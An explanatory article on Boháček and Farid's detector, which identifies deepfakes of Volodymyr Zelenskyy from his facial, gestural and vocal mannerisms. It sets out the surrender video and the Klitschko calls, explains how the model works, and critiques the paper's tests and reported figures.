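# Matyas Bohacek and Hany Farid on protecting world leaders against deepfakes

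## The fake surrender video and the ways to detect a deepfake

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, Boháček and Farid (2022) proposed a defence for politicians, whom a convincing fake could hurt most during an election or a war. Their software learns from several hours of authentic video how one person's face, arms and voice move together, and rejects video that does not fit the pattern. They tested it on Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion.

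Matyáš Boháček was at a Prague secondary school when the paper came out, and had already co-written work on recognising sign language from body poses. Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, works on digital forensics, the detection of manipulated images and recordings, and wrote *Photo Forensics* (2016). He has continued to work on impersonation. In *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, Norman and Farid (2025) look for signs of it in unnatural patterns of facial measurements.

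### The surrender video of March 2022

Boháček and Farid write that in the early days of the invasion, Zelenskyy warned that Russia would produce a deepfake of him admitting defeat. An official warning on Facebook, quoted by IFLScience, told readers to imagine the president making a surrender statement on television, and explained that the video would be made with machine learning to sow panic and make troops retreat. The post described such videos as "almost impossible to distinguish from the real ones", but the one that later appeared was easy to recognize as fake.

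On 16 March 2022 hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24. According to the *Russian War Report* (2022) by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), the channel's news ticker began to show messages in Zelenskyy's name. They urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claimed that the president had tried to take Donbas, failed and fled Kyiv. A deepfake video with a similar message appeared the same day. A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared the video two hours after it was created, according to the file's metadata, and users of the Russian social network VKontakte spread it further.

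Television viewers most likely read the message as text while visitors to a website saw the video, although Boháček and Farid also write that the video appeared briefly on Ukrainian television. According to Mimikama's translation of the channel's own statement, the hackers had hit the "running line" of the broadcast and the news website Segodnya. Digital Watch's *Deepfake of Zelenskyy tells Ukrainian troops to ‘surrender’* likewise puts the message on the live ticker and the video on the station's website, and Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) reports that a summary of the video ran as text under the broadcast. 13News Now reported that the video aired, but relied on a machine translation of the channel's statement that does not mention the ticker. A picture caption in the DFRLab report also says that the video aired, but the text beneath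 the caption does not.

Within hours, Zelenskyy responded with a short video of his own and called the messages a childish provocation. Ukrainians mocked the fake's picture and sound. Snopes pointed to a head too large or small for its body, and 13News Now used a reverse image search to match the static background to a photograph of a press conference on 24 February. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter took the fake down. DFRLab noted that some Russian commenters still believed it was real, speculating that Zelenskyy might have posted it in desperation and then changed his mind.

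Nobody needed a classifier to discredit the fake surrender video in March 2022, because the warning, the quick reply and the poor workmanship were enough. The case for building one was that later fakes might be more convincing. Experts were already saying that such attempts would not "always be so bad", according to the headline of Hetzner and Kahn (2022), *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*.

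### The Klitschko calls

Boháček and Farid give a second example, which has held up less well. Three months after the surrender video, they write, the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each had a long video conversation with a deepfake of Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv.

Someone posing as Klitschko certainly made the calls. Meyer (2022), in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe*, described them city by city. Michael Ludwig of Vienna suspected nothing and issued a press release about the call. José Luis Martínez-Almeida of Madrid hung up after a few minutes. In Berlin, Franziska Giffey grew suspicious when the caller wanted to speak Russian through a translator, although Klitschko speaks fluent German, and then asked for help in sending Ukrainian men home to fight. *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (DW, 2022) reports that her call lasted 15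 minutes. Giffey immediately said it had been a deepfake, and the mayor of Budapest said the same of his own call.

Within two days, the journalist Daniel Laufer had a different explanation. The five published images of the call exactly matched frames of a real interview that Klitschko had given in April, available on YouTube, in both expression and background. Laufer also saw none of the blemishes that face-generating software tends to leave around a moving head. Laufer suggested that the callers might have cut the interview into snippets and played them in a new order, and that the mayors might have blamed the jumps on a bad connection.

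Germany's federal office for IT security (BSI) came to the same view a month later. In *Deepfakes* (2022), an episode of the office's podcast, BSI specialist Markus Ullmann said that the call was "kein Deepfake" (not a deepfake) and that its makers had probably used no AI at all. He added that nobody minded the mismatch between lips and words because there was a translator. Ullmann acknowledged that the office had no source material and relied on Laufer's analysis, which rested on five stills. Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022) reported that two Russian comedians had claimed responsibility.

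The evidence therefore favours re-cut genuine footage, at least for Berlin, without quite proving it. The PNAS paper appeared in November, after both Laufer's analysis and the podcast, and calls the impostor a deepfake with no caveat. If Laufer is right, the face and arms that Giffey saw were Klitschko's own, and software that models how Klitschko moves would have found little wrong except a mismatch between picture and sound. Ullmann suggested a much simpler remedy, checking through another channel that the request really comes from the person's office. In Madrid and Budapest, the request had come from a spoofed email address.

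### Who controls the movements

Whether such software can work on a true deepfake depends on where the movements in the video come from. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of deepfake.

In a face-swap deepfake, one person's face replaces another's in an existing video. The politician's features sit on top of somebody else's performance, so the expressions, the turns of the head and everything below the neck belong to the other person. A puppet-master deepfake also has a performer behind it, who sits in front of a camera and acts out what the target should say and do; the software then animates an image of the target with those head movements, eye movements and expressions. (Later papers speak of avatars or reenactment.)

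In a lip-sync deepfake, software alters only the mouth region in a real video of the target to match a new soundtrack. The brows, head and hands still move as they did in the original video. The actor and director Jordan Peele made a well-known example in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that all three types of deepfake leave a behavioural flaw. Either the face moves like the impersonator controlling it, or the mouth's movements don't match the rest of the face. Lip-sync fakes should be the hardest to detect this way, since most of what they show is genuine, and the results confirm this.

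### Three families of detection

*Protecting President Zelenskyy Against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022), the preprint that preceded the PNAS paper, sorts detection methods into three families and gives the arguments for and against each.

Learning-based detectors train on large collections of real and fake videos to learn which features separate the two. They can pick up detailed and subtle traces of synthesis, but they often fail on fakes unlike those in the training data, and an adversary can defeat them with changes designed to mislead the classifier. Simple laundering, which means recompressing or resizing the fake, is sometimes enough to remove the traces.

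The preprint cites as evidence the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020, in which 2,116 teams competed for a million dollars. The teams received 23,654 real videos and 104,500 deepfakes made from them. The best detector was right on 65% of 4,000 videos that the organisers had held back, half of them real, compared with 50% for guessing. People were not clearly better. In a study by Matthew Groh and colleagues that the preprint also cites, untrained participants who watched one video at a time recognised 66% of the deepfakes. Their accuracy rose to 73% when they could see the prediction of the contest's top model and revise their answers. Pooling all the participants' answers, without the model's help, gave 80%. These figures are for the deepfakes and detectors of that period.

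Artifact-based methods look for flaws that researchers have specified in advance, from odd pixels to implausible behaviour. Boháček and Farid say these methods exploit inconsistencies that are hard to circumvent or launder, but cover only some kinds of deepfake and often need a human to annotate the video. They seem to overstate the methods' resilience a little. Agarwal and colleagues describe a detector that relied on people in early face-swaps hardly blinking, because the photographs used to make the face-swaps rarely showed closed eyes. Soon after the detector was published, new synthesis software added blinking. Agarwal and colleagues also say that laundering easily destroys pixel-level artifacts, so the claim of resilience fits higher-level flaws better.

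Identity-based detection checks whether the person in a video behaves or looks like the person supposedly shown, however the video was made. According to Boháček and Farid, this approach resists both adversarial changes and laundering, and it works on many kinds of deepfake. However, it requires a separate model for every person, usually built from hours of authentic footage, which is practical for a few world leaders and hardly anyone else. In the preprint, they add that mannerisms depend partly on context. A leader may be stiffer in a public address than in an unscripted interview, so a model built from one may not fit the other. They omit this drawback from the list in the PNAS version, though the earlier work on politicians had shown how serious it could be.

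### The 2019 model of five American politicians

The Zelenskyy model builds on that earlier work, a 2019 paper by Agarwal and colleagues. The paper's premise is that people move their faces in distinct, though probably not unique, ways as they speak. Obama, for instance, tended to tilt his head up when he smiled and down when he frowned.

To capture such habits, the software measures 20 things in every frame. Sixteen are action units, numbered facial muscle movements such as raising the inner brow. The other four are the nod of the head, its sideways tilt, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips. For each 10-second segment, it then computes the Pearson correlation for every pair of measurements, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the two rise and fall together. Twenty measurements make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so each segment becomes a list of 190 numbers.

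A one-class support vector machine, a classifier trained on only one kind of example, learns the region that a politician's authentic segments occupy and flags whatever falls outside it. The team avoided the usual two-class design because, when they plotted the data, the lip-sync fakes of Obama lay much closer to the real Obama than to random people. A classifier trained to separate Obama from strangers would have classified nearly all of the fakes as real.

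They built models of Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren, each from 2.2 to 12.5 hours of speech. They tested the models against 1,004 random people, comedians who impersonate the five, and face-swaps that put each politician's face on the matching comedian. The comedians are a sensible choice, since they imitate mannerisms for a living. They also tested Obama's model, but not the others, against lip-sync and puppet-master fakes.

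*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* reports each detector's AUC, which measures how well it ranks real segments above fake ones. An AUC of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The scores below are for 10-second segments of Obama.

| Real Obama against | All 190 correlations | Best 29 correlations | Best 29, after recompression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random people | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Comedic impersonators | 94% | 94% | 93% |
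| Face-swap deepfakes | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Lip-sync deepfakes | 83% | 95% | 92% |
| Puppet-master deepfakes | 97% | 98% | 96% |

With all 190 correlations, the method was weakest on lip-sync fakes, as expected. Cutting the list to 29 fixed this, but the team chose the 29 partly by using a random tenth of the impostor segments, including deepfakes. The 95% therefore doesn't measure how well the method detects a kind of fake its designers had never seen. The method did well on the laundering test, shown in the last column. For comparison, the team ran a learning-based detector trained on another collection of fakes, without adapting it to their videos. It scored 84% on face-swap frames, 71% after the team recompressed the videos, and exactly 50% on lip-sync fakes at either quality.

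For the other four politicians, the average AUC ran from 92% for Trump to 98% for Warren. A detector with an AUC in the nineties can still be awkward to use. If the threshold lets through only 1% of the lip-sync fakes, the full Obama model recognises just 30% of the genuine 10-second segments. For Trump against face-swaps, the figure is 31%. When the team took the median score over a whole continuous take, the Obama figure rose from 30% to 70%. Average AUC also rose with segment length, from 80% for 2-second segments to 96% for 10 seconds and 98% for 20.

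The Obama model's performance fell most when the context changed. It had been trained on his weekly addresses, in which he spoke to the camera. On other videos of him facing a camera, such as the announcement of Osama bin Laden's death, the average AUC fell only to 91%. On interviews in which he looked at the interviewer, or paused and looked down before answering, it fell to 61%, not far above chance. Retraining the model with interviews included raised the AUC to 82%. Agarwal and colleagues suggested using either a wider range of footage for each person or a separate model for each setting. For Zelenskyy, Boháček and Farid took the first approach, using 506 minutes of video that showed him in public addresses, at press briefings, in a bunker and in an armchair.

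## How the model turns video into a profile of one speaker

Boháček and Farid's software cuts the Zelenskyy footage into 157,746 ten-second segments and turns each one into a list of 780 numbers. A new segment starts every sixth of a second, so neighbouring segments share more than 98% of their footage. Boháček and Farid misstate this overlap in both versions of their paper, giving it as a sixth of a second in PNAS and 5 seconds in the preprint. Cutting the 506 minutes of footage in either way would yield only a few thousand segments. In the 2019 study, *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, each segment started five frames after the last, which is a sixth of a second at 30 frames a second.

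### Forty signals

Twenty signals come from the face. They are the same 16 action units and four measurements of the head and mouth that the 2019 model used. In every frame, OpenFace2, an open-source program for analysing faces, estimates the strength of 17 action units, which cover the brows, eyelids, cheeks, nose, lips, chin and jaw. Boháček and Farid drop one of them, the blink, because it did not help tell people apart.

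They leave out left and right head turns, which they also found were not distinctive. Agarwal's 2021 dissertation, *Detecting Synthetic Faces by Understanding Real Faces*, which includes the 2019 work, gives another reason: people turn their heads differently when speaking to a large crowd than when speaking to one person.

Twelve signals describe the arms. A body-tracking program called BlazePose finds the horizontal and vertical position of both shoulders, elbows and wrists. The software expresses these positions relative to a box centred on the speaker's chest, 8 head-heights wide and 6 high, whose top left corner is (0, 0) and bottom right corner is (1, 1). If the head is 100 pixels tall, the box measures 800 by 600 pixels, and a wrist 200 pixels to the left of the chest and 150 below it has the coordinates (0.25, 0.75). Boháček had used the same box in his work on sign language. Boháček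 and Farid also tried to describe gestures in higher-level units, like the action units used for the face, but plain coordinates worked better. The tracking ends at the wrist, so the model has no data on the fingers.

The last eight signals, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, describe the sound of the voice. The software measures how much energy a short stretch of audio has at each frequency. It adds up the energy in bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, which roughly matches human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each sum. This gives an outline of the sound, with peaks at the frequencies where the voice is strong. The discrete cosine transform then compresses the outline into eight numbers. The lower-numbered ones describe its broad shape, such as whether low frequencies outweigh high ones, and the others describe finer detail. The numbers change with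 the shape of the mouth and throat, so they reflect the sounds of speech as well as the timbre of the voice.

To compare the voice with a wrist, the software needs measurements of both at the same moments. Boháček and Farid do not explain how they align the audio with the video frames or how long each stretch of audio is, so anyone rebuilding the model would have to guess.

### From signals to correlations

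At 30 frames a second, a segment has 300 frames, and the 40 signals produce 12,000 values. The model keeps none of these values, only the correlation between each pair of signals. Boháček and Farid don't name the type of correlation, but the 2019 model that they extend used Pearson's:

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

Here xₜ and yₜ are the values of two signals in frame t, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the segment. The correlation r is positive when both signals tend to be above average in the same frames, reaching 1 when they move in perfect proportion, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

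In an invented example with five frames, the head's rotation during a nod is 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 degrees, and the vertical position of a wrist is 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrist position increases by 0.1 for every 2 degrees of rotation, so the correlation is r = 1. If the wrist positions are instead 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, they differ from their average only in the second frame, by −0.1, and in the fourth, by +0.1. The head is 0.4 degrees above its average of 1.6 in both frames, so the products of these deviations, −0.04 and +0.04, cancel out and r = 0.

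The wrist moves between 0.2 and 0.4 in both versions, and the head moves identically, so anyone who looked at one signal at a time would find the two speakers much alike. How much people nod and move their hands depends on the topic and their mood as well as the person. Whether the hand moves with the nod depends more on habit. The correlation also stays the same if every movement doubles in size, so a lively speech and a subdued one by the same person can have similar profiles.

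The formula misses some habits. In the second version, the wrist makes the same movement as in the first, but one frame later. A speaker whose hand always trails the nod may therefore show no correlation between the two movements.

Adding a constant to a signal doesn't change r, so a microphone that alters the sound in the same way throughout a segment should have little effect. After the logarithm, its effect is roughly a constant added to each voice signal. Background noise is a bigger problem because it changes the signals unevenly. The box around the speaker can affect the correlations only if it moves or changes size during a segment.

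Forty signals make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs:

| Pairs of signals | Calculation | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Within the face | 20 × 19 / 2 | 190 |
| Within the arms | 12 × 11 / 2 | 66 |
| Within the voice | 8 × 7 / 2 | 28 |
| Face with arms | 20 × 12 | 240 |
| Face with voice | 20 × 8 | 160 |
| Arms with voice | 12 × 8 | 96 |

The last three rows add up to 496, so almost two thirds of the profile describes how the face, arms and voice vary together. By coincidence, the preprint's model also had 496 correlations. It did not use voice, and its 32 signals made 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs in total.

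Some evidence suggests that such profiles differ between people. When Agarwal plotted the 2019 correlations in two dimensions, the segments of the five American politicians formed separate clusters. But five people are too few to show that a profile is unique.

### A boundary around one speaker

Each segment is now a point in a space with 780 dimensions. The classifier learns which part of that space belongs to Zelenskyy from authentic segments alone. A two-class design would have had trouble with lip-sync fakes in 2019. Agarwal also gives a practical reason for using only authentic segments, which is that nobody can collect a representative set of fakes while the techniques for making them keep changing.

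Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, introduced the one-class support vector machine for problems of this sort. It looks for a small region that contains most of the training points. The version used for Zelenskyy measures the similarity of two segments x and y with a Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

The term ‖x − y‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their 780 correlations. Identical segments have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart. The classifier then gives a new segment x the score

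f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ

where the xᵢ are training segments, the αᵢ are weights and ρ is an offset. Training sets the weights and the offset. Segments well inside the region receive a weight of zero, so the sum involves only those on its edge or outside it. A positive score puts the new segment inside the region, and a negative one puts it outside.

The number γ determines how far the influence of each training segment reaches, according to *RBF SVM parameters*, a page in the manual for the widely used software library scikit-learn. Suppose two segments differ by 0.1 in each of their 780 correlations, which makes the squared distance 7.8. If γ is 0.01, their similarity is 0.92. If γ is 1, it is 0.0004, and the classifier treats them as almost completely different. The model recognises only near-copies of its training footage if γ is too large, but if γ is too small, the region no longer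 follows the shape of the training data and may include other people.

The other setting, ν, lies between 0 and 1 and sets the maximum share of training segments that can fall outside the region. This lets the boundary leave out some odd moments in real footage, such as a coughing fit or a tracking error. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that the limit holds. The weights add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn), where n is the number of training segments. Every segment outside the region has the maximum weight, so at most νn segments can fall outside it.

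No formula gives the right γ, so Boháček and Farid try a grid of values for γ and ν on the training set. They don't state how they judged which combination was best. The criterion matters because authentic footage can show that a region is too tight, but can hardly show that it is too loose. The 2019 team solved this by choosing the values that best separated each politician from a sample of random people. Footage of other people therefore influenced those models, even though they were trained only on footage of the politician.

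Boháček and Farid use validation data to set the score threshold, rather than using the natural threshold of zero. They randomly assign 80% of the authentic segments to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. After training, they score the validation segments and pick the threshold that accepts a chosen share of them as Zelenskyy, called the true positive rate. They do this for rates of 95%, 99% and 99.9%. The validation set has nearly 15,800 segments, so the 99% threshold rejects about 158 real ones and the 99.9% threshold about 16. They repeat the procedure ten times with new random splits and average the results.

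The threshold controls only how often the model rejects the real Zelenskyy. A lower cut-off accepts more genuine video but may also admit more impostors, and only tests on other people and on fakes can measure how many. A ten-minute speech contains about 3,500 overlapping segments. If the model accepts 99.9% of genuine segments, it will still reject three or four from a real speech of that length, on average. At 95%, it will reject about 177. Judging a whole speech therefore requires a rule for combining the scores, such as the median that the 2019 team used.

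### What each kind of deepfake disturbs

In a face-swap deepfake, the performer supplies all the movement, so the 496 correlations within and between face and arms should match the performer's habits instead of the politician's. If the performer also does the voice, the other 284 correlations, which all involve the voice, should match the performer's habits too. A good voice clone might match the politician's 28 correlations within the voice, but the 256 that connect the voice with the face and arms would still depend on how the performer moved.

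A puppet-master deepfake has the same weakness in the face and head, but how it treats the arms depends on the software. Agarwal describes a technique that in its basic form produced only a floating head on a black background, so the body tracker would have no real arms to measure. If the arms are visible but perfectly still, the formula for r divides zero by zero. Boháček and Farid do not explain how their software handles either case.

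Lip-sync deepfakes are hard to detect because the head and arms are real. Nine of the facial signals describe the brows, eyelids, cheeks, nose and head, and the forger leaves these and all 12 arm signals mostly unchanged. The 210 correlations among these 21 signals remain genuine. The 11 signals for the mouth, chin and jaw and the 8 for the voice are new, with 171 correlations among them. Good software may reproduce many of those correctly because its purpose is to fit the lips to the sound.

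That leaves 399 correlations between a genuine signal and a new one. These should expose the fake, because the nods and gestures come from a different speech. But many of them may not help. If a speaker's left wrist and lip corners move independently in real video, their correlation is near zero, and it will stay near zero when the mouth is replaced. The model can detect the fake only where the speaker has a consistent habit that links the mouth or voice to the rest of the body.

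The results for Obama fit this reasoning. Agarwal reports that the five most useful correlations all involved the mouth, such as the one between the nod of the head and the gap between the lips. The Zelenskyy model also uses the voice, which adds 168 of its 399 correlations and so provides more ways to detect a mismatch.

### Footage and setting

In Boháček and Farid's experience, a model needs at least 8 hours of video, which software can collect from a few online archives within hours. They report no experiment that varies the amount. The 8 hours must refer to the total footage, because only four fifths of the 8.4 hours of Zelenskyy video, about 6.7 hours, is used for training. The 2019 models used half as many signals and as little as 2.2 hours of video.

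Other designs need far less footage of each person. Agarwal trained a neural network on the facial behaviour of 5,994 people and combined it with face recognition. To check videos of American politicians, this system needed only 4-second reference clips of each one. It was right 94.0% of the time with 100 clips per person (less than seven minutes of video) and 97.7% of the time with 2,000. But it is designed to detect face-swaps, and Agarwal expected it to perform poorly on lip-sync fakes.

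Boháček and Farid's software removes footage in which the camera pans or zooms, because this would add movement that isn't the speaker's. It detects camera movement from large changes in the outer tenth of the picture on either side, assuming that the speaker is in the middle. The full model also needs visible arms and a soundtrack. Agarwal warns that estimates of action units may become unreliable when a speaker keeps looking away, so the face should point roughly towards the camera. A suspect video has to meet the same conditions, which rules out close-ups that end at the collar and clips shorter than 10 seconds.

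Boháček and Farid warned in the preprint that the setting matters too. Their footage consists of 207 minutes of press briefings, 161 minutes in an armchair, 91 minutes of public addresses and 47 minutes in a bunker, and a single region has to cover all four. Other settings could change the correlations for reasons unrelated to identity. For instance, a president holding a microphone can't move that hand freely with each nod.

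Agarwal used the neural network to examine the effect of setting in videos of 28 actors, each speaking in several situations. Each actor behaved less consistently across situations than within one, but different actors did not resemble one another even in the same situation. A person's profile therefore depends partly on setting, and the practical risk for Zelenskyy is that the model rejects a genuine speech because he gave it somewhere new.

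## What the Zelenskyy tests showed and left untested

Boháček and Farid had 506 minutes of real Zelenskyy video and three minutes of fake video. Two of the fake minutes came from three lip-sync deepfakes that a team at the AI video company Colossyan made for the study. The third was the surrender video of March 2022, the only fake in the tests that was made to deceive.

The rest of the test material consisted of decoys, videos of other people that stand in for deepfakes. Of these, 57 minutes were interviews with Jacinda Ardern, Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Boris Johnson, Angela Merkel, Vladimir Putin and Wladimir Klitschko. Bohacek and Farid call all seven world leaders, but Klitschko is a former boxing champion and the brother of Kyiv's mayor. Another 63 minutes came from FaceForensics++, a research collection of short face videos, and showed 250 people without sound, for an average of 15 seconds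 each. These clips belong to a part of the collection named after FaceShifter, a face-swapping program, so they may be face-swaps of strangers instead of untouched video, but nobody in them poses as Zelenskyy.

Boháček and Farid justify the decoys by pointing out that an impostor's movements drive a face-swap or puppet-master deepfake, so a plain video of the impostor should score about the same as the finished fake. The 2019 tests in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* support this. With all 190 correlations, the AUCs for random people and for face-swaps differed by at most four points for each of the five politicians. Comedic impressionists were, on average, no harder to detect than random people, so their absence from the Zelenskyy tests probably matters little.

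The argument does not cover lip-sync deepfakes, in which most of the movement is the politician's own. An interview with Angela Merkel cannot stand in for a real Zelenskyy video with altered mouth movements. The evidence on this type of fake, which should be the hardest to detect, is the two minutes of video from Colossyan.

### What each signal contributed

The table shows the percentage of segments that the model rejected when Boháček and Farid set it to accept 99.9% of real ones. The model should have rejected every segment in the table.

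| Signals used | Other leaders | FaceForensics++ | Lip-sync fakes | Surrender video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 90.34 | 82.80 | 12.30 | 75.34 |
| Arms | 52.21 | 55.12 | 1.04 | 18.33 |
| Voice | 20.92 | 0.00 | 6.66 | 92.96 |
| Face and arms | 100 | 100 | 93.83 | 100 |
| Arms and voice | 86.37 | 56.97 | 50.39 | 100 |
| Face and voice | 99.29 | 70.75 | 92.95 | 100 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

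The full model also rejected every decoy and fake segment at the other two settings, which accept 95% and 99% of real segments.

The lip-sync results are the most informative. The arms in those videos are Zelenskyy's, so the arms-only model correctly accepted 99% of the segments. The face-only model flagged only 12% as fake. Combining face and arms raised that to 94%, as one would expect if the new mouth movements no longer fit the original gestures.

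Adding the voice caught the remaining 6%, but this improvement is based on very little video. Two minutes yield roughly 540 overlapping segments, so 6% is about 33 of them, and a single 15-second stretch could contain them all.

The voice alone was a poor guide to identity. The voice-only model mistook almost 80% of the other leaders' segments for Zelenskyy, although it caught most of the surrender video. It also accepted every silent FaceForensics++ segment. Bohacek and Farid note that voice signals bring no benefit for videos without sound, but adding them to the face model lowered detection of these segments from 83% to 71%. It is unclear how the software fills in the missing voice correlations. The face and arms caught all the decoys without the voice, so their detection did not depend on the silence.

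The June 2022 preprint used no voice signals and had a smaller, 50-minute FaceForensics++ sample. In it, Boháček and Farid report that combining face and arm signals caught 94.9% of the lip-sync segments and all the other fakes and decoys, while accepting 97.1% of real segments. They ran the winning model from the Deepfake Detection Challenge on the same videos, and it correctly classified 13.3% of the lip-sync material and 1.7% of the surrender video.

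Bohacek and Farid caution that comparing their model with the challenge winner is "not entirely fair", because theirs has to recognise only one man while the winner is a general detector. On the other hand, the winner could examine a whole video, while theirs processed 10 seconds at a time. They do not mention a further problem with comparing the two on the other leaders, where their model scores 100% and the winner 73.1%. A general detector should classify a genuine interview with Merkel as real, whereas the Zelenskyy model should reject it, so the two scores measure different things. Only the results on the four fakes are comparable, and there the difference is very large.

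### Four fakes

The detector caught all four fakes, but four is too few to show how reliably it would catch others. A detector that catches only 47% of such fakes would still catch four in a row about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 47%. For the three lip-sync fakes alone, it could be as low as 37%. These limits assume that the four are a random sample of the fakes a president might face. Three of them came from one company, so the real uncertainty is larger.

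The fakes and decoys together produced 25,267 segments, but the large number adds little evidence because neighbouring segments overlap by 98%. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured the effect of overlap in data from motion sensors that people wore or carried. When they made consecutive windows overlap by 75%, they had almost four times as many test windows but less than twice as much information.

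Shi and colleagues also show that the right unit to count depends on the question. In a simulation, they compared two equally accurate classifiers to see which would do better on new people. Treating every window as an independent test led to the false conclusion that one was better 72% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Counting people instead of windows lowered this to 5.5%. Likewise, the number of fakes is the relevant count for judging how the Zelenskyy model would handle a new fake.

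The 250 strangers are the best evidence in the study. If the model rejected all of them, its true rejection rate for people like them is at least 98.8%, at 95% confidence. If it rejected all seven leaders, the lower bound for them is only 65%.

The choice of decoys can change the results considerably. At the 95% setting, the arms-only model caught 95.7% of the FaceForensics++ segments in the preprint, which had fewer than 30 people from that collection, but 66.1% in the PNAS version, which had 250.

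### Zelenskyy's habits

Boháček and Farid retrained the model on random subsets of 10 to 600 of the 780 correlations, a hundred times for each size, to find out how many it needs. They tested these versions on the other leaders and the four fakes. At the 99.9% setting, the median version using 400 correlations caught 99.5% of the segments, and the median version using 600 caught 99.99%. These rates mainly reflect performance on the leaders, who account for 57 of the 60 minutes in this test.

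They then trained 4,000 classifiers, each on ten randomly chosen correlations, and rated every correlation by the average performance of the classifiers that used it. The median accuracy of these classifiers was only 2.4%. The correlation between the sideways movements of the right elbow and right shoulder had the highest rating, 18.1%. Zelenskyy tends to gesture with his left arm and let the right one hang, so his right elbow and shoulder move together when he sways.

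The height of the mouth opening paired with the dimpling of the cheeks came next, at 12.6%, followed by a pair of voice signals at 10.4%. Nodding paired with the height of the right wrist scored 8.0%. The fifth pair, at 7.9%, was the muscle movements that pull the lip corners up and down. Boháček and Farid trace this to a slightly uneven smile, in which the right side of Zelenskyy's mouth turns up and the left side down. OpenFace2 gives one strength per action unit for the whole face, so the model measures only how the two opposing movements vary together, not the unevenness itself.

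The preprint has a rather different ranking from the same footage. Its top three correlations all link Zelenskyy's nod to his arms, beginning with the height of the right elbow. The elbow and shoulder of his left arm also rank above those of the right, which fits poorly with the explanation about the hanging right arm. Chance may account for some of this, because the preprint used only 500 classifiers and each correlation appeared in about ten of them, compared with about 50 in the later version. The later ranking is more reliable, but the descriptions of individual habits are best read as illustrations.

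According to both versions of the paper, a few habits are not enough to identify Zelenskyy reliably. Boháček and Farid found that a classifier using the preprint's 20 highest-ranked correlations caught only 63.4% of the leaders' and fake segments, so a forger who reproduced the uneven smile would gain little.

### The 99.9% in the press release

Scimex's *AI good at spotting a deepfake video* includes a PNAS press release that credits the model with "a 99.9% performance accuracy rate". The summary above the release mentions tests on deepfake videos of Zelenskyy, so readers will probably conclude that the model catches 999 out of 1,000 fakes.

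In the paper, 99.9% is the highest of the three true positive rates that Boháček and Farid chose in advance, so it is a rate for correctly identifying real segments. The measured rate for catching fakes was 100%, on the four videos described above. The press release most likely presented the rate for real segments as the rate for catching fakes.

The figure also doesn't apply to whole videos. Even at the 99.9% setting, the model would wrongly reject three or four segments of a typical real ten-minute address, and the paper has no rule for combining the segment results into one verdict. If one rejected segment were enough to classify a video as fake, and errors were independent, only about 3% of real ten-minute addresses would pass. Errors in overlapping segments cluster, so more would pass in practice, but the rule would still be bad.

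The 2019 team's rule uses the median score, which scattered errors barely affect, but the rule would also miss a small forgery. Changing three seconds of a real ten-minute address, enough to insert or remove a "not", would affect about 78 segments, or 2% of the total, and hardly move the median. At the 95% setting, a real address of that length produces about 177 false rejections on average, so those 78 would be hard to notice. The four test fakes don't show whether a rule could catch such a small change, because the model rejected every segment of each and any reasonable rule would have caught them.

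### Near-copies in the test set

The most serious weakness is that Boháček and Farid split overlapping segments of real footage at random between the training and test sets. With 80% of the segments in training, about 96% of the test segments have an almost identical immediate neighbour in the training set. The test therefore measured whether the model recognises moments it has almost seen before, not how often it accepts a new speech.

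Researchers who classify movement from sensor data know this problem well. In *Too Good To Be True*, Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023) found 18 studies, many of them in leading journals, that split their windows at random and so probably overstated their accuracy. One study they discuss detected eating from a sensor near the temple. Its accuracy was 94.4% with a random split and 89% on people who were not in the training data, even though its windows did not overlap. Part of that drop reflects differences between people. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) better isolates the effect of overlap. With random splits and all other settings equal, starting a window every 100 readings instead of every 2 lowered precision by a median of 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that loss came from having fewer windows to train on.

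Tello and colleagues recommend splitting data by group, so that all data from one person or one recording date stay together in either the training set or the test set. For Zelenskyy, the natural group is a speech. The 2019 team had already taken a step in this direction by using separate continuous takes for training and testing, according to *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*.

A result in the preprint suggests that the problem is real. Boháček and Farid set the threshold to accept 99% of the training segments, but the model accepted only 97.1% of the test segments, even though nearly all of these were close copies of training material. Its rate of wrongful rejection was almost three times the intended 1%. In the PNAS version, they set the threshold on separate validation segments, and the gap disappeared. But the validation segments are near-copies too, so this result doesn't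 show how the model would perform on a speech from another day.

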